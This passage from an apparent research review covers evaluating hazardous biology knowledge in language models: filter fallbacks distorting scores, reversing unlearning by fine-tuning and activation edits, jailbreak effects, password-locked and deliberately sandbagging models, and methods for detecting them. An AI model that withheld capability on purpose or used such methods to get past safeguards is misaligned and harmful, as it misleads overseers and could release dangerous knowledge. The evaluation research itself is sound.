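The mixed score can be much further off when the weaker model performs poorly. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) covers the next version, released in September, with Opus 5 and Opus 4.8 as substitutes. On SRE Bench, an engineering benchmark, the older models helped with 195 of the 262 tasks. The last row of the table is calculated from the published figures.

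| Scoring | Fable 5, GPQA Diamond | Fable 5.1, SRE Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Fallback answers included | 93.18% | 22.90% |
| Flagged tasks counted as failures | 55.56% | 10.69% |
| Only tasks with no fallback | 89% to 100% | 42% |

Fable 5.1 solved 28 of the 67 tasks it handled alone (42%), nearly twice the mixed score. Those tasks may have been easier than the rest, so 42% isn't a reliable estimate for the whole benchmark either.

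A real hazard test would be even less informative. Vals AI found that Fable 5 refused nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions. If the filter blocked all 1,273 WMDP biology questions, the score would be 0% if refusals were counted as wrong and 25% if they were counted as guesses. With the fallback on, the score would be Opus 4.8's. None of these scores would depend on how much Fable 5 knew.

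### How evaluators reported the refusals

Artificial Analysis (2026), another testing company, included the fallback answers and published a single mixed score. On Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test covering many subjects, Fable 5's mixed score was 53%. Opus 4.8 answered the 9% of questions affected by the filter, so the mixed score differs by at most nine points from what Fable 5 would have scored alone.

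The safety filter interrupted Fable 5 on about 35% of the long computer tasks in Agents' Last Exam, so the paper separately compares models on the tasks that Fable 5 completed without interruption. Fable 5 passed 22.8% of these, GPT-5.5 passed 23.8% and Opus 4.8 passed 15.8%. This comparison is fair because all the models face the same tasks, but it can't show how Fable 5 would have done on the interrupted tasks.

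Evaluators could also miss the fallback. In Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, the switch to Opus 4.8 appeared in a separate log, not in the answer. Anyone who saved only the answers would have credited them all to Fable 5.

ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a test of abstract reasoning, declined to run its verified tests on Fable 5. Anthropic required every user of the model to let it keep prompts and outputs for 30 days, and the foundation did not want to expose its private questions. Researchers with private hazard questions, such as the 122 that Li and colleagues held back from WMDP, would also have to choose between exposing their questions and not testing the model with them.

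*BioDisclose* (2026), a benchmark that measures how much dangerous biomedical information a model gives away, is a good example of how to report results for models behind filters. Its main score counts a blocked request as no disclosure, because the user got nothing. It also reports how often each company's filter blocked a request and gives a second set of results that excludes blocked requests. A reply that opens with a refusal but then gives the information counts as a disclosure.

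### Scores that move while the model stays the same

Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 soon after its launch and later re-released it with an added cybersecurity filter. Mercor's *Fable 5 is back. Here's what changed* reports that the model's score on a software engineering benchmark fell by about 10 points, to 54.8%. Nearly all of the loss came from debugging tasks, where the score fell from 69.67% to 50.33%. On professional-services tasks, where the new filter had little to flag, the score hardly changed (43.6% before, 43.3% after). One would expect this pattern if the filter caused the drop and the model itself was unchanged.

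Anthropic changed Fable 5's biology filter in August. According to *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company had deliberately launched the model with almost all biology questions blocked. It then rewrote the filter's rules and retrained the filter, which cut biology-related fallbacks in its products by about 85%. By then, flagged questions went to Opus 5 instead of Opus 4.8.

Both of Vals AI's GPQA figures for Fable 5 could therefore be out of date, even though the change was to the filter, not the model. The lower figure would probably rise because the filter would flag fewer science questions, and the higher one could change because a different model would answer the flagged questions. A score on hazard questions would probably change much less, because most of the newly allowed questions concern everyday health and education, and the filter still blocks questions on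 virology, toxicology and molecular design.

The software used to run a test can change the result. LatchBio, which makes software for biologists, ran its biology benchmarks on Fable 5.1 the day the model was released. On one benchmark, the model refused 49.3% of the time in a program called Pi but only 16.8% of the time in Claude Code, though the tasks were the same. On another benchmark, it answered only 7 of 100 tasks, and it refused nearly all of the biosecurity tasks. Most of the biosecurity refusals came almost instantly, which suggests that a filter blocked the question before the model started work.

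Filters can also block questions that have nothing to do with weapons. In *EnigmaForge*, Eisner (2026) tested 25 models on 600 logic puzzles hidden in stories and old documents. Filters blocked Fable 5 on 206 of them and Fable 5.1 on 585. Fable 5.1 scored between 0.91 and 1.00 out of 1 on the 14 puzzles it answered, but its average over all 600 was 0.023 because blocked puzzles counted as zero. Eisner reports such averages as lower bounds on ability.

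### What sets off a filter

If a filter reacts mainly to certain words, rewording a hazard question may get it past the filter without revealing any hidden knowledge in the model. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, July 2026) reports evidence that filters do work this way. The benchmark has 61 routine tasks adapted from published biology research and 46 tasks with a concealed hazard. The routine tasks often contain alarming words, such as the name of a toxin in work that resembles antivenom research. The hazardous tasks avoid such words and hide the danger in an attached file that the model has to analyse, such as a protein sequence.

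The team ran every task three times on each of 16 combinations of a model and the software that runs it as an agent. Refusal rates ranged from 7% to 74% on the routine tasks and from 1% to 62% on the hazardous ones. Nearly every combination refused a larger share of the routine tasks than of the hazardous ones.

Most of the refusals came from filters that acted before the model could reason about the task. The team could tell these from the model's own refusals because each company's filter leaves a recognisable message or code. With GPT-5.5, the filter blocked 40% of the routine tasks and the model refused another 4%. The 4% understates how often the model refuses, because the blocked tasks never reached it. It refused about 7% of the tasks that did.

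In a second experiment, the team asked the models to judge whether each task was safe to carry out. GPT-5.5 now rejected 20% of the routine tasks itself, but its filter still blocked 40%, so the new instruction seems to have had no effect on the filter.

Wintermute and colleagues also note that combinations refusing many routine tasks tended to refuse many hazardous ones. They take this as a sign that the same surface wording triggers both kinds of refusal, but some companies' filters may instead be stricter about biology in general. The higher refusal rate on routine tasks is better evidence for their explanation, although the two sets of tasks differ in more than wording.

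An evaluator who replaces technical terms with everyday words, as Doshi and Stickland did with unlearned models, could therefore see a filtered model's score rise sharply. To interpret the rise, the evaluator needs to know which questions the filter blocked in each version. If accuracy on the answered questions stays the same, the rewording has probably just let more questions through the filter. If blocked questions go to a fallback model, the rewording may also change which model answers, which alone could change the score.

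### Testing a version without the safeguards

Developers can test the model without the filter. They can also test a helpful-only model, which has had no refusal training. Anthropic did both for its June 2026 system card.

The card covers three automated tests of knowledge and skills relevant to known biological weapons. One is the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), which has questions about solving practical problems in virology experiments, often with images. The other two cover long virology tasks and the design of DNA fragments that could get past the safety checks of companies that make DNA to order. Anthropic ran all three on an early helpful-only version of Mythos 5 because its ordinary models may refuse such questions. It ran the tests related to new biological weapons on the final Mythos 5 because those tests did not lead to refusals.

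The helpful-only version scored 56% on the VCT, while human experts averaged 22.1%. Anthropic did not compare this version directly with the final Mythos 5, but expects the two to have broadly similar dangerous capabilities. Running both on harmless biology questions would have been a simple check.

A model without refusal training may still hold back. Anthropic had another of its models search 2,440 test transcripts for signs of refusal or deliberate underperformance. Of these, 1,700 came from biology tests of the helpful-only version. A researcher then read the nine most strongly flagged transcripts. In six, the helpful-only version considered refusing but did the task anyway. In two, it decided not to try too hard to get past the DNA safety checks. The ninth was about not gaming a benchmark.

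Anthropic acknowledges that this adds some uncertainty to its biology results but thinks the effect was small, because the model's hesitation did not seem to make its work worse. That is reasonable for the transcripts it examined, but the check relies on visible signs, so it would probably have missed a model that deliberately gave a wrong answer without saying so. The card also reports only an overall VCT score, not the number of refusals, so readers can't calculate the model's accuracy on the questions it answered.

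Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 is less clear about which version Anthropic tested. It first says that all the risk tests used the final Mythos 5.1. It later says that the tests on known biological weapons were "prone to refusal-based underperformance", so several of the scores come from an earlier helpful-only version. It does not identify those scores. It again reports that the helpful-only version occasionally refused or underperformed, and concludes that this did not significantly affect the results.

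The VCT score in this card is 58%, but Anthropic had also updated the software that runs the test. The update raised Mythos 5's score from 56% to 59% and lowered Opus 5's from 59% to 55%, which reversed their order. Small differences between VCT scores in different cards are therefore weak evidence of a change in what the models know.

### Outside testers

Some outside organisations also get access to models without the filters. SecureBio, which designs biosecurity tests, had access to early versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 for a week in April 2026, with the biology filter switched off. The later version scored 52.0% on the VCT and refused no questions. On a similar test about high-risk human pathogens, it scored 64.7% and refused 0.1% of questions. Because there were so few refusals, the scores hardly depend on how SecureBio counted refusals.

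The comparison with other models depends on how refusals are counted. SecureBio left out refused questions when it calculated accuracy, and by that measure an older model, Claude Opus 4, did better than GPT-5.5 on the pathogen test. But Opus 4 had refused more than 90% of the questions, so a fairer comparison would have scored GPT-5.5 on only the questions that Opus 4 answered.

Even with its safety filter off, GPT-5.5 often refused when SecureBio gave it longer protein design tasks. Switching off a filter does not undo a model's refusal training, so testing this way reveals less than testing a helpful-only model would. The refusals were also hard to score. In one task, the model declined in every run but often then described a "safer" alternative that met many of the original requirements. Excluding those runs, or scoring them as zero, would hide knowledge the model had shown.

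Most researchers have no such access. Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, argue that companies' reports on biological risk leave out so many details that outsiders have to take much of them on trust. They add that companies may have an incentive to test too little or understate what they find, because a worrying result could bring extra safety requirements. They would trust outside testers more, but note that these testers often can't test the newest models before release. Access has improved somewhat since then. Anthropic now gives some outside testers versions of its models with and without safety training, though it chooses who gets them.

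### Which route answers which question

Testing the public product is the right way to find out what an ordinary user can get from it. A correct answer is also good evidence that the model has the relevant knowledge, if the evaluator can confirm from the logs which model produced it and the answer is unlikely to be a guess. A blocked question is no evidence either way, so a low score through a filter can't show that the model lacks the knowledge. The result applies only to the filter in use at the time, so an evaluator should record the date, the software and the fallback settings, and repeat the test after each update.

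If the evaluator uses jailbreak prompts to get past the filter, the prompts can also make the model's answers less accurate, an effect called the jailbreak tax. A low score could then come from the filter, the model's own refusals, the jailbreak prompt or a real lack of knowledge. Most outsiders can measure only the effects of the filter and the refusals with any confidence.

A low score from a helpful-only model without filters is much stronger evidence that the knowledge is missing, because most of these complications are removed. Testing this version can overstate the immediate danger, since the public can't use it. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* makes this objection to testing Fable 5 without its classifiers. But the knowledge in the weights still matters if the safeguards fail. Anthropic warns that a determined state could have a significant chance of accessing Mythos 5's biological abilities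 without the safeguards, for example by stealing the weights.

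## What follows when no change of wording brings the answers back?

A model's score on hazard questions can stay near chance through translations, open-ended questions and jailbreak prompts, even with the filter switched off. The model may lack the facts, it may have them in its weights but not produce them in response to any prompt the evaluator tried, or it may be withholding them on purpose. All three produce the same wrong answers, so an evaluator who can only send prompts can do little more to tell them apart. An evaluator with access to the weights can train the model a little more and test it again.

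### Further training on text without the answers

The text used for further training must not contain the answers, because the model could then learn them from that text. If the score jumps after training on harmless text, the model already had the knowledge. This happened when Łucki and colleagues used ten examples to retrain a model that had been through RMU, an unlearning method.

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, turned this idea into a more demanding test:

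1. Collect facts that the model knew before unlearning, chosen so that knowing some of them doesn't help anyone guess the rest.
2. Divide them into five groups and make the model unlearn all five.
3. Train the unlearned model on four of the groups, as multiple-choice questions with the right answers.
4. Test it on the fifth group.

The training can't teach the model the answers in the fifth group, but it can undo a general habit of not answering. If unlearning produced only that habit, the answers in the fifth group come back too.

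Their definition of removal is strict. Take the question of whether the World Health Organization dates from 1948 or 1949. If unlearning has removed the answer (1948), nobody should be able to tell from the weights which year was the true one. In symbols,

$$I(U(\theta); Y) = 0,$$

where $\theta$ is the model's weights before unlearning, $U(\theta)$ is the weights afterwards, $Y$ is the answer, and $I$ is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. Nobody can calculate this for a real model, so accuracy on the fifth group stands in for it.

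Deeb and Roger ran the test mainly on Llama 3 8B, with GradDiff, RMU and a method that trains the model on wrong answers. One of their four sets of facts came from WMDP. They removed near-duplicates and questions that test skills, which left 785 of the 3,260 biology and cybersecurity questions, in five groups of 157. They gave each unlearned model and the original the same extra training before comparing them, so practice with the format could not explain the result. On all the facts the model had learned in its original training, including those from WMDP, the unlearned models reached at least 88% of the original's accuracy.

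That figure doesn't allow for guessing. If the original model scored 60%, for example, 88% of its accuracy would be about 53%, and the recovered share after correcting for guessing would be 79%. Most of the knowledge would still have survived.

The test also worked on a model known to still contain the facts it was getting wrong. Deeb and Roger taught a model the birth years of invented people by training only the first half of its layers. They then made it unlearn some of those birth years by training only the second half, which left the layers that had learned the facts unchanged. Accuracy on the unlearned birth years fell to 35%. After they retrained the model on some of those birth years, it got 83% of the others right.

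But the test doesn't always bring facts back. In an experiment that used ordinary unlearning on invented birth years, models treated with GradDiff or the wrong-answer method recovered less than 35% of the original model's accuracy, though the RMU model still recovered most of it. Deeb and Roger suspect that facts learned in a short extra round of training are stored less deeply and are easier to erase. If so, experiments on invented authors, which supply most of the evidence on translation, may make unlearning look more thorough than it would be for hazardous knowledge.

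Small flaws in the data can also make the test misleading. In an early version, a few of the invented people shared a name, and the unlearned birth years appeared to come back. When Deeb and Roger replaced the duplicates, most of this apparent recovery disappeared for the same two methods.

Failing to recover the answers through training does not prove that the knowledge was removed, either. If each fact were hidden in a different place in the model, training on some of them might not bring back the others. Deeb and Roger acknowledge this and describe their test as stricter than earlier ones, but not a guarantee of removal.

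### How quickly the answers return

Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, show how much a prompt-only re-test can miss. They tested 65 unlearned versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, made with eight methods. They attacked each version in five ways that changed the prompt and six that changed the model's weights or activations. They also tried translation and very long prompts full of examples, but dropped both attacks because they consistently failed.

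The table gives scores on the WMDP biology questions for the best version from each method.

| Method | Standard questions | Best prompt attack | Best attack on the model itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 70% | 75% | 71% |
| GradDiff | 25% | 27% | 67% |
| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% |
| RMU with latent adversarial training | 32% | 39% | 64% |
| Representation Noising | 29% | 30% | 65% |
| ELM | 24% | 38% | 71% |
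| Representation Rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% |
| TAR | 28% | 29% | 36% |
| PullBack & proJect | 31% | 32% | 64% |

Representation Rerouting would have passed almost any re-test based on prompts, because the best prompt attack raised its score by only two points. Changing the model itself raised the score by 40 points. TAR was the only method whose score stayed low after such changes, but the text its models produced was often not fluent.

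Some of the attacks in the last column trained the model on hazardous biology papers, which may have taught it some of the answers. A more telling test used a single training step on 64 short passages from harmless biology papers. It raised the scores of six of the eight methods by more than 25 points (25 points is about 318 of the 1,273 questions). The passages came to at most 33,000 tokens, far too little text to teach a model that many specialised facts, even if they contained a few of the answers.

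The speed of recovery matters because a model has to be trained on a new fact, usually more than once, to learn it, but may need only one small change to stop suppressing all the facts it already has. According to the paper's summary, unlearning can be undone within 16 training steps, although its appendix lists some runs of 25 or 50. Even 50 steps is very little compared with the training that put the knowledge there.

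Further training can also indicate what untried prompts might recover. The better of two kinds of training attack did at least as well as the best prompt attack on 64 of the 65 models. It did at least as well as a private attack from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, on 60 of the 65. An evaluator who sees no recovery from either prompts or training therefore has much better evidence than one who has tried only prompts. But a large recovery from training doesn't mean that a working prompt exists. If a company keeps its model's weights private, knowledge that only training can recover is less dangerous.

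### Removing a direction from the activations

Łucki and colleagues also recovered the RMU model's answers without training, by removing a direction from its activations. An August 2026 replication tried a similar procedure on six unlearned versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and the results depended heavily on the unlearning method. The original model scored 73.2% on the biology questions. Removing a direction raised the RMU model's score from 28.0% to 53.9% and the NPO model's from 26.6% to 56.4%. The score of a model trained to say it doesn't know rose only from 34.9% to 42.1%, and the GradDiff model showed no confirmed recovery.

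The same replication tested whether unlearning is just a form of refusal by looking for a direction that controls refusals. The result was clear only for a model trained with a variant of RMU. Removing its refusal direction cut refusals of harmful requests from 98% to zero but did not raise its score on the hazard questions. Something other than ordinary refusal was suppressing the answers, at least in that model.

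Failing to find a direction is weak evidence that the knowledge is gone. When the six models were trained on school mathematics problems, which contain no biology, GradDiff's score rose from 26.4% to 54.1%. Its general-knowledge score also rose by about 30 points, so the training had probably repaired a model that could hardly answer anything. But mathematics problems can't supply answers about biology, so those answers must already have been in the model.

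Counting recovered multiple-choice answers overstates how much usable knowledge came back. After a direction was removed, the RMU model and its variant changed some of their answers, but only 40% to 47% of their explanations for those answers supported the correct option. The samples were small, and the models also gave many contradictory explanations for questions they had answered correctly all along.

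### Models that never learned the facts

All of these checks assume that a model without the knowledge would behave differently, and testing that assumption requires such a model. For *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch. They removed documents about hazardous biology from some models' training data and left another's unfiltered.

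The strong filter dropped any document containing at least two terms from a list of about 6,000, or 8% to 9% of the documents. A weaker filter used a second program to keep some of the harmless documents that the list had flagged in the last stage of training. Neither filter had a clear effect on general knowledge. The word list caught 98% of the hazardous documents in a labelled test set, so the filtered models probably saw a little hazardous material, but far less than the unfiltered model.

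The table gives their scores on different versions of the WMDP biology questions.

| Questions | Unfiltered | Strong filter | Weak filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,273 | 52.8% | 39.9% | 41.2% |
| 405 that other models could answer from the options alone | 73.3% | 49.1% | 56.8% |
| The remaining 868 | 43.2% | 34.7% | 33.9% |
| 1,076 with the options hidden | 36.3% | 24.4% | 26.8% |

A model trained on almost none of the hazardous material still answers about 40% of the full question set correctly. Much of this must come from clues in the options, since always choosing the longest option scores 46%. General biology knowledge probably also helps. The filtered models score at chance when the options are hidden.

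So 25% is the wrong baseline for these questions. Measured from 25%, the strongly filtered model keeps 54% of the unfiltered model's above-chance accuracy, which an evaluator could easily mistake for surviving knowledge. The opposite mistake is also possible, because an unlearned model that scores close to 25% has probably lost more than the hazardous facts, as with the cybersecurity questions.

### How the filtered models respond to the same checks

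O'Brien and colleagues hid the answer options and also tried adding 16 worked examples or text from an automated jailbreak search to the prompt. They did not paraphrase or translate the questions. The filtered models resisted both additions fairly well, especially when the options were hidden. Compared with an unfiltered model treated with Representation Rerouting, they gave more correct answers with the worked examples and fewer, on average, with the jailbreak text.

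Further training separated the two kinds of model far more clearly. When O'Brien and colleagues trained them on ordinary Wikipedia articles, Representation Rerouting quickly stopped working, while the filtered models' scores did not change. The models had the same design, size and extra training. The main difference was whether they had ever learned the facts, so this is the best evidence that fast recovery is a sign of stored knowledge.

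O'Brien and colleagues report that the filtered models substantially resisted training on the hazardous papers themselves, even after 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. That is at least 9,000 times as much text as in the single step that brought the answers back in most of the unlearned Llama models. The comparison is rough because the models and training settings differ, but the settings are unlikely to explain such a large gap.

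Training on nearly 99,000 multiple-choice questions, with hazardous biology filtered out, made little difference either. It raised a filtered model's score on the 868 harder questions from 33.9% to 35.8%, and the unfiltered model's score by about the same amount. A gain after harmless training is therefore a sign of hidden knowledge only if it is much larger than this, such as 25 points.

One attack by O'Brien and colleagues raised the filtered models' multiple-choice scores surprisingly far. They searched for small changes to the activations that would make a model answer 32 practice questions correctly, then applied those changes to other questions. The attack failed when the answer options were hidden. They suggest that it had taught the models general tricks for picking the right option. Without a filtered model for comparison, the higher scores would have looked like recovered knowledge.

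### Using such a model as a control

A prompt that hints at the answers can raise even the filtered models' scores, since they did well when they were shown a passage that contained the answer. The recovered share allows for this if the score of a model known to lack the facts replaces the 25%, as in Skow and colleagues' experiments:

$$\text{recovered share} = \frac{S_{\text{re-test}} - S_{\text{control}}}{S_{\text{original}} - S_{\text{control}}}$$

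The scores for the unlearned, original and control models should come from the same questions and prompts. Suppose that with some jailbreak prompt the unlearned model scores 45%, the original 53% and the control 41%. The usual formula measures from chance (25%) and gives a recovered share of 20/28, or 71%. Measuring from the control instead gives 4/12, or 33%, so the prompt recovered some knowledge, but less than half as much as the first figure suggests.

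The ideal control is a model that differs from the original only in its training data, but very few evaluators can afford to train one. Even for O'Brien and colleagues' small models, the contract for the computing power to train them came to $476,000. Those models are public, though, so anyone can check whether a new prompt or attack raises the score of a model that never learned the material.

### Models that withhold their answers

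Harmless training may not work on a model that underperforms on purpose. To study such models, researchers build password-locked ones, which perform well only when the prompt contains a password. Testing with the password shows that the ability is there, so researchers can measure how much of it a method recovers without the password.

In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained models to answer well when given a password and to imitate a weaker model otherwise. They then tried to recover the hidden ability through further training, without using the password. For tasks with long answers, such as writing code, a single good example was often enough to recover most of it. MMLU's multiple-choice questions required a few hundred examples. They suggest that a single letter gives the model less to learn from than a whole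 solution does. Hazard questions are also multiple-choice, so an evaluator should probably plan for hundreds of examples too.

The choice of training examples also matters. Training on one group of locked MMLU subjects usually unlocked the others, sometimes even when each group had its own password. Training on a subject where the model had not been underperforming worked much less well. Training on harmless biology or Wikipedia might therefore reveal nothing about a model that withholds only hazardous biology, although it exposes retained knowledge in most unlearned models. Deeb and Roger avoid this problem by training on some hazard questions and testing on others.

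Greenblatt and colleagues also tried training without any correct examples, by rewarding the model whenever it answered correctly. This usually worked if the locked model was right often enough to receive rewards. It worked badly on mathematics, where the locked model was almost never right.

The researchers who built the password-locked models did not measure what prompts could recover, and they consider these models a poor test of prompting because they had not tried to protect them against jailbreak prompts. Real sandbagging could also be harder to undo than a password lock, which is a simple rule. In a small experiment, models locked from the start of training needed two to four times as many examples to unlock as models locked afterwards.

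Evaluators can also disturb a model that is holding back by adding noise, meaning small random changes, to its weights. *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models* (2024) reports that noise raised the scores of models told to underperform and of password-locked models. Noise never raised the locked models' scores when the prompt contained the password. Noise can't add facts, so a higher score suggests that it has disrupted whatever was holding the model back. The right amount of noise varied with the model and the test, so an evaluator has to try many levels and guard against picking one that raised the score by chance.

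In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) tested how well investigators could identify underperforming models. At the UK AI Security Institute, one team prepared five models, two of which deliberately underperformed on some tests, and another team tried to work out which ones. Without training the models, the investigators classified one of the five correctly. When they could train them, they classified two correctly, still below the 50% expected from random guessing.

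Prompting was unreliable, but training on a single correct answer from the test restored full performance in every sandbagging model. It sometimes raised the scores of honest models too, so a rise didn't prove that a model had been sandbagging. That ambiguity matters much less when the goal is to measure what a model can do, because the higher score is the better estimate whatever had been holding it down. Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend such training as a precaution, even when nobody can tell whether a model is sandbagging.

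### Suspicious patterns of answers

An evaluator without access to the weights can still look at which questions a model gets wrong. People who truly lack knowledge mostly miss the hard questions. Someone who fails easy ones and passes hard ones may be cheating, careless or pretending. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, applied this idea to language models with a statistical method from human testing. It estimates the probability that model $m$ passes question $j$ as

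$$P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a_j(\theta_m - b_j)}}$$

where $\theta_m$ is the model's ability, $b_j$ is the question's difficulty, and $a_j$ is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. With $a_j = 1$, a model passes a question two units below its ability 88% of the time and one two units above it 12% of the time. The chance that it fails the easy one and passes the hard one is only 0.12 × 0.12, or about 1.4%. Over many questions, such oddities add up to a pattern that an honest model would rarely produce.

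The team prompted some models to change their behaviour under test on every question (uniform sandbagging), some only in one category of harm (targeted), and some only when a certain phrase appeared (triggered). The team set the detection threshold so that it would wrongly flag 10% of ordinary models.

| Check | Targeted | Triggered | Uniform |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unusual pattern of answers | 90% | 97% | 35% |
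| Pattern, or a shift from past ability | 94% to 97% | 94% to 97% | 94% to 97% |

The first check missed most uniform sandbagging because a model that changes its behaviour everywhere looks like an ordinary model with a different ability. Comparing the model's ability on a 40-question test with an earlier estimate caught 84% of those cases.

However, these were harmful requests rather than hazard questions, and a refusal counted as a pass. The prompts told the models to be as cautious as possible, so the models were exaggerating their safety, not hiding knowledge. The method might work equally well on withheld facts, but nobody has shown that here. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues also note that they did not test models trained to evade it.

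False alarms would be a problem in practice. If five models in a hundred were sandbagging on selected questions, the pattern check would flag nearly all five, but also nine or ten that were not sandbagging.

Using the full method on hazard questions would require answers from many other models, to estimate how hard each question is, and an earlier ability estimate for the same model, made when it was answering honestly. A new model has no such estimate. One from an earlier saved version could be a substitute, but that version may really have known less.

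Even with a good record, evaluators could not tell from a fall in ability what had caused it. Unlearning and refusal training also lower a model's score on hazard questions, so the comparison would flag every model on which either method had been effective.
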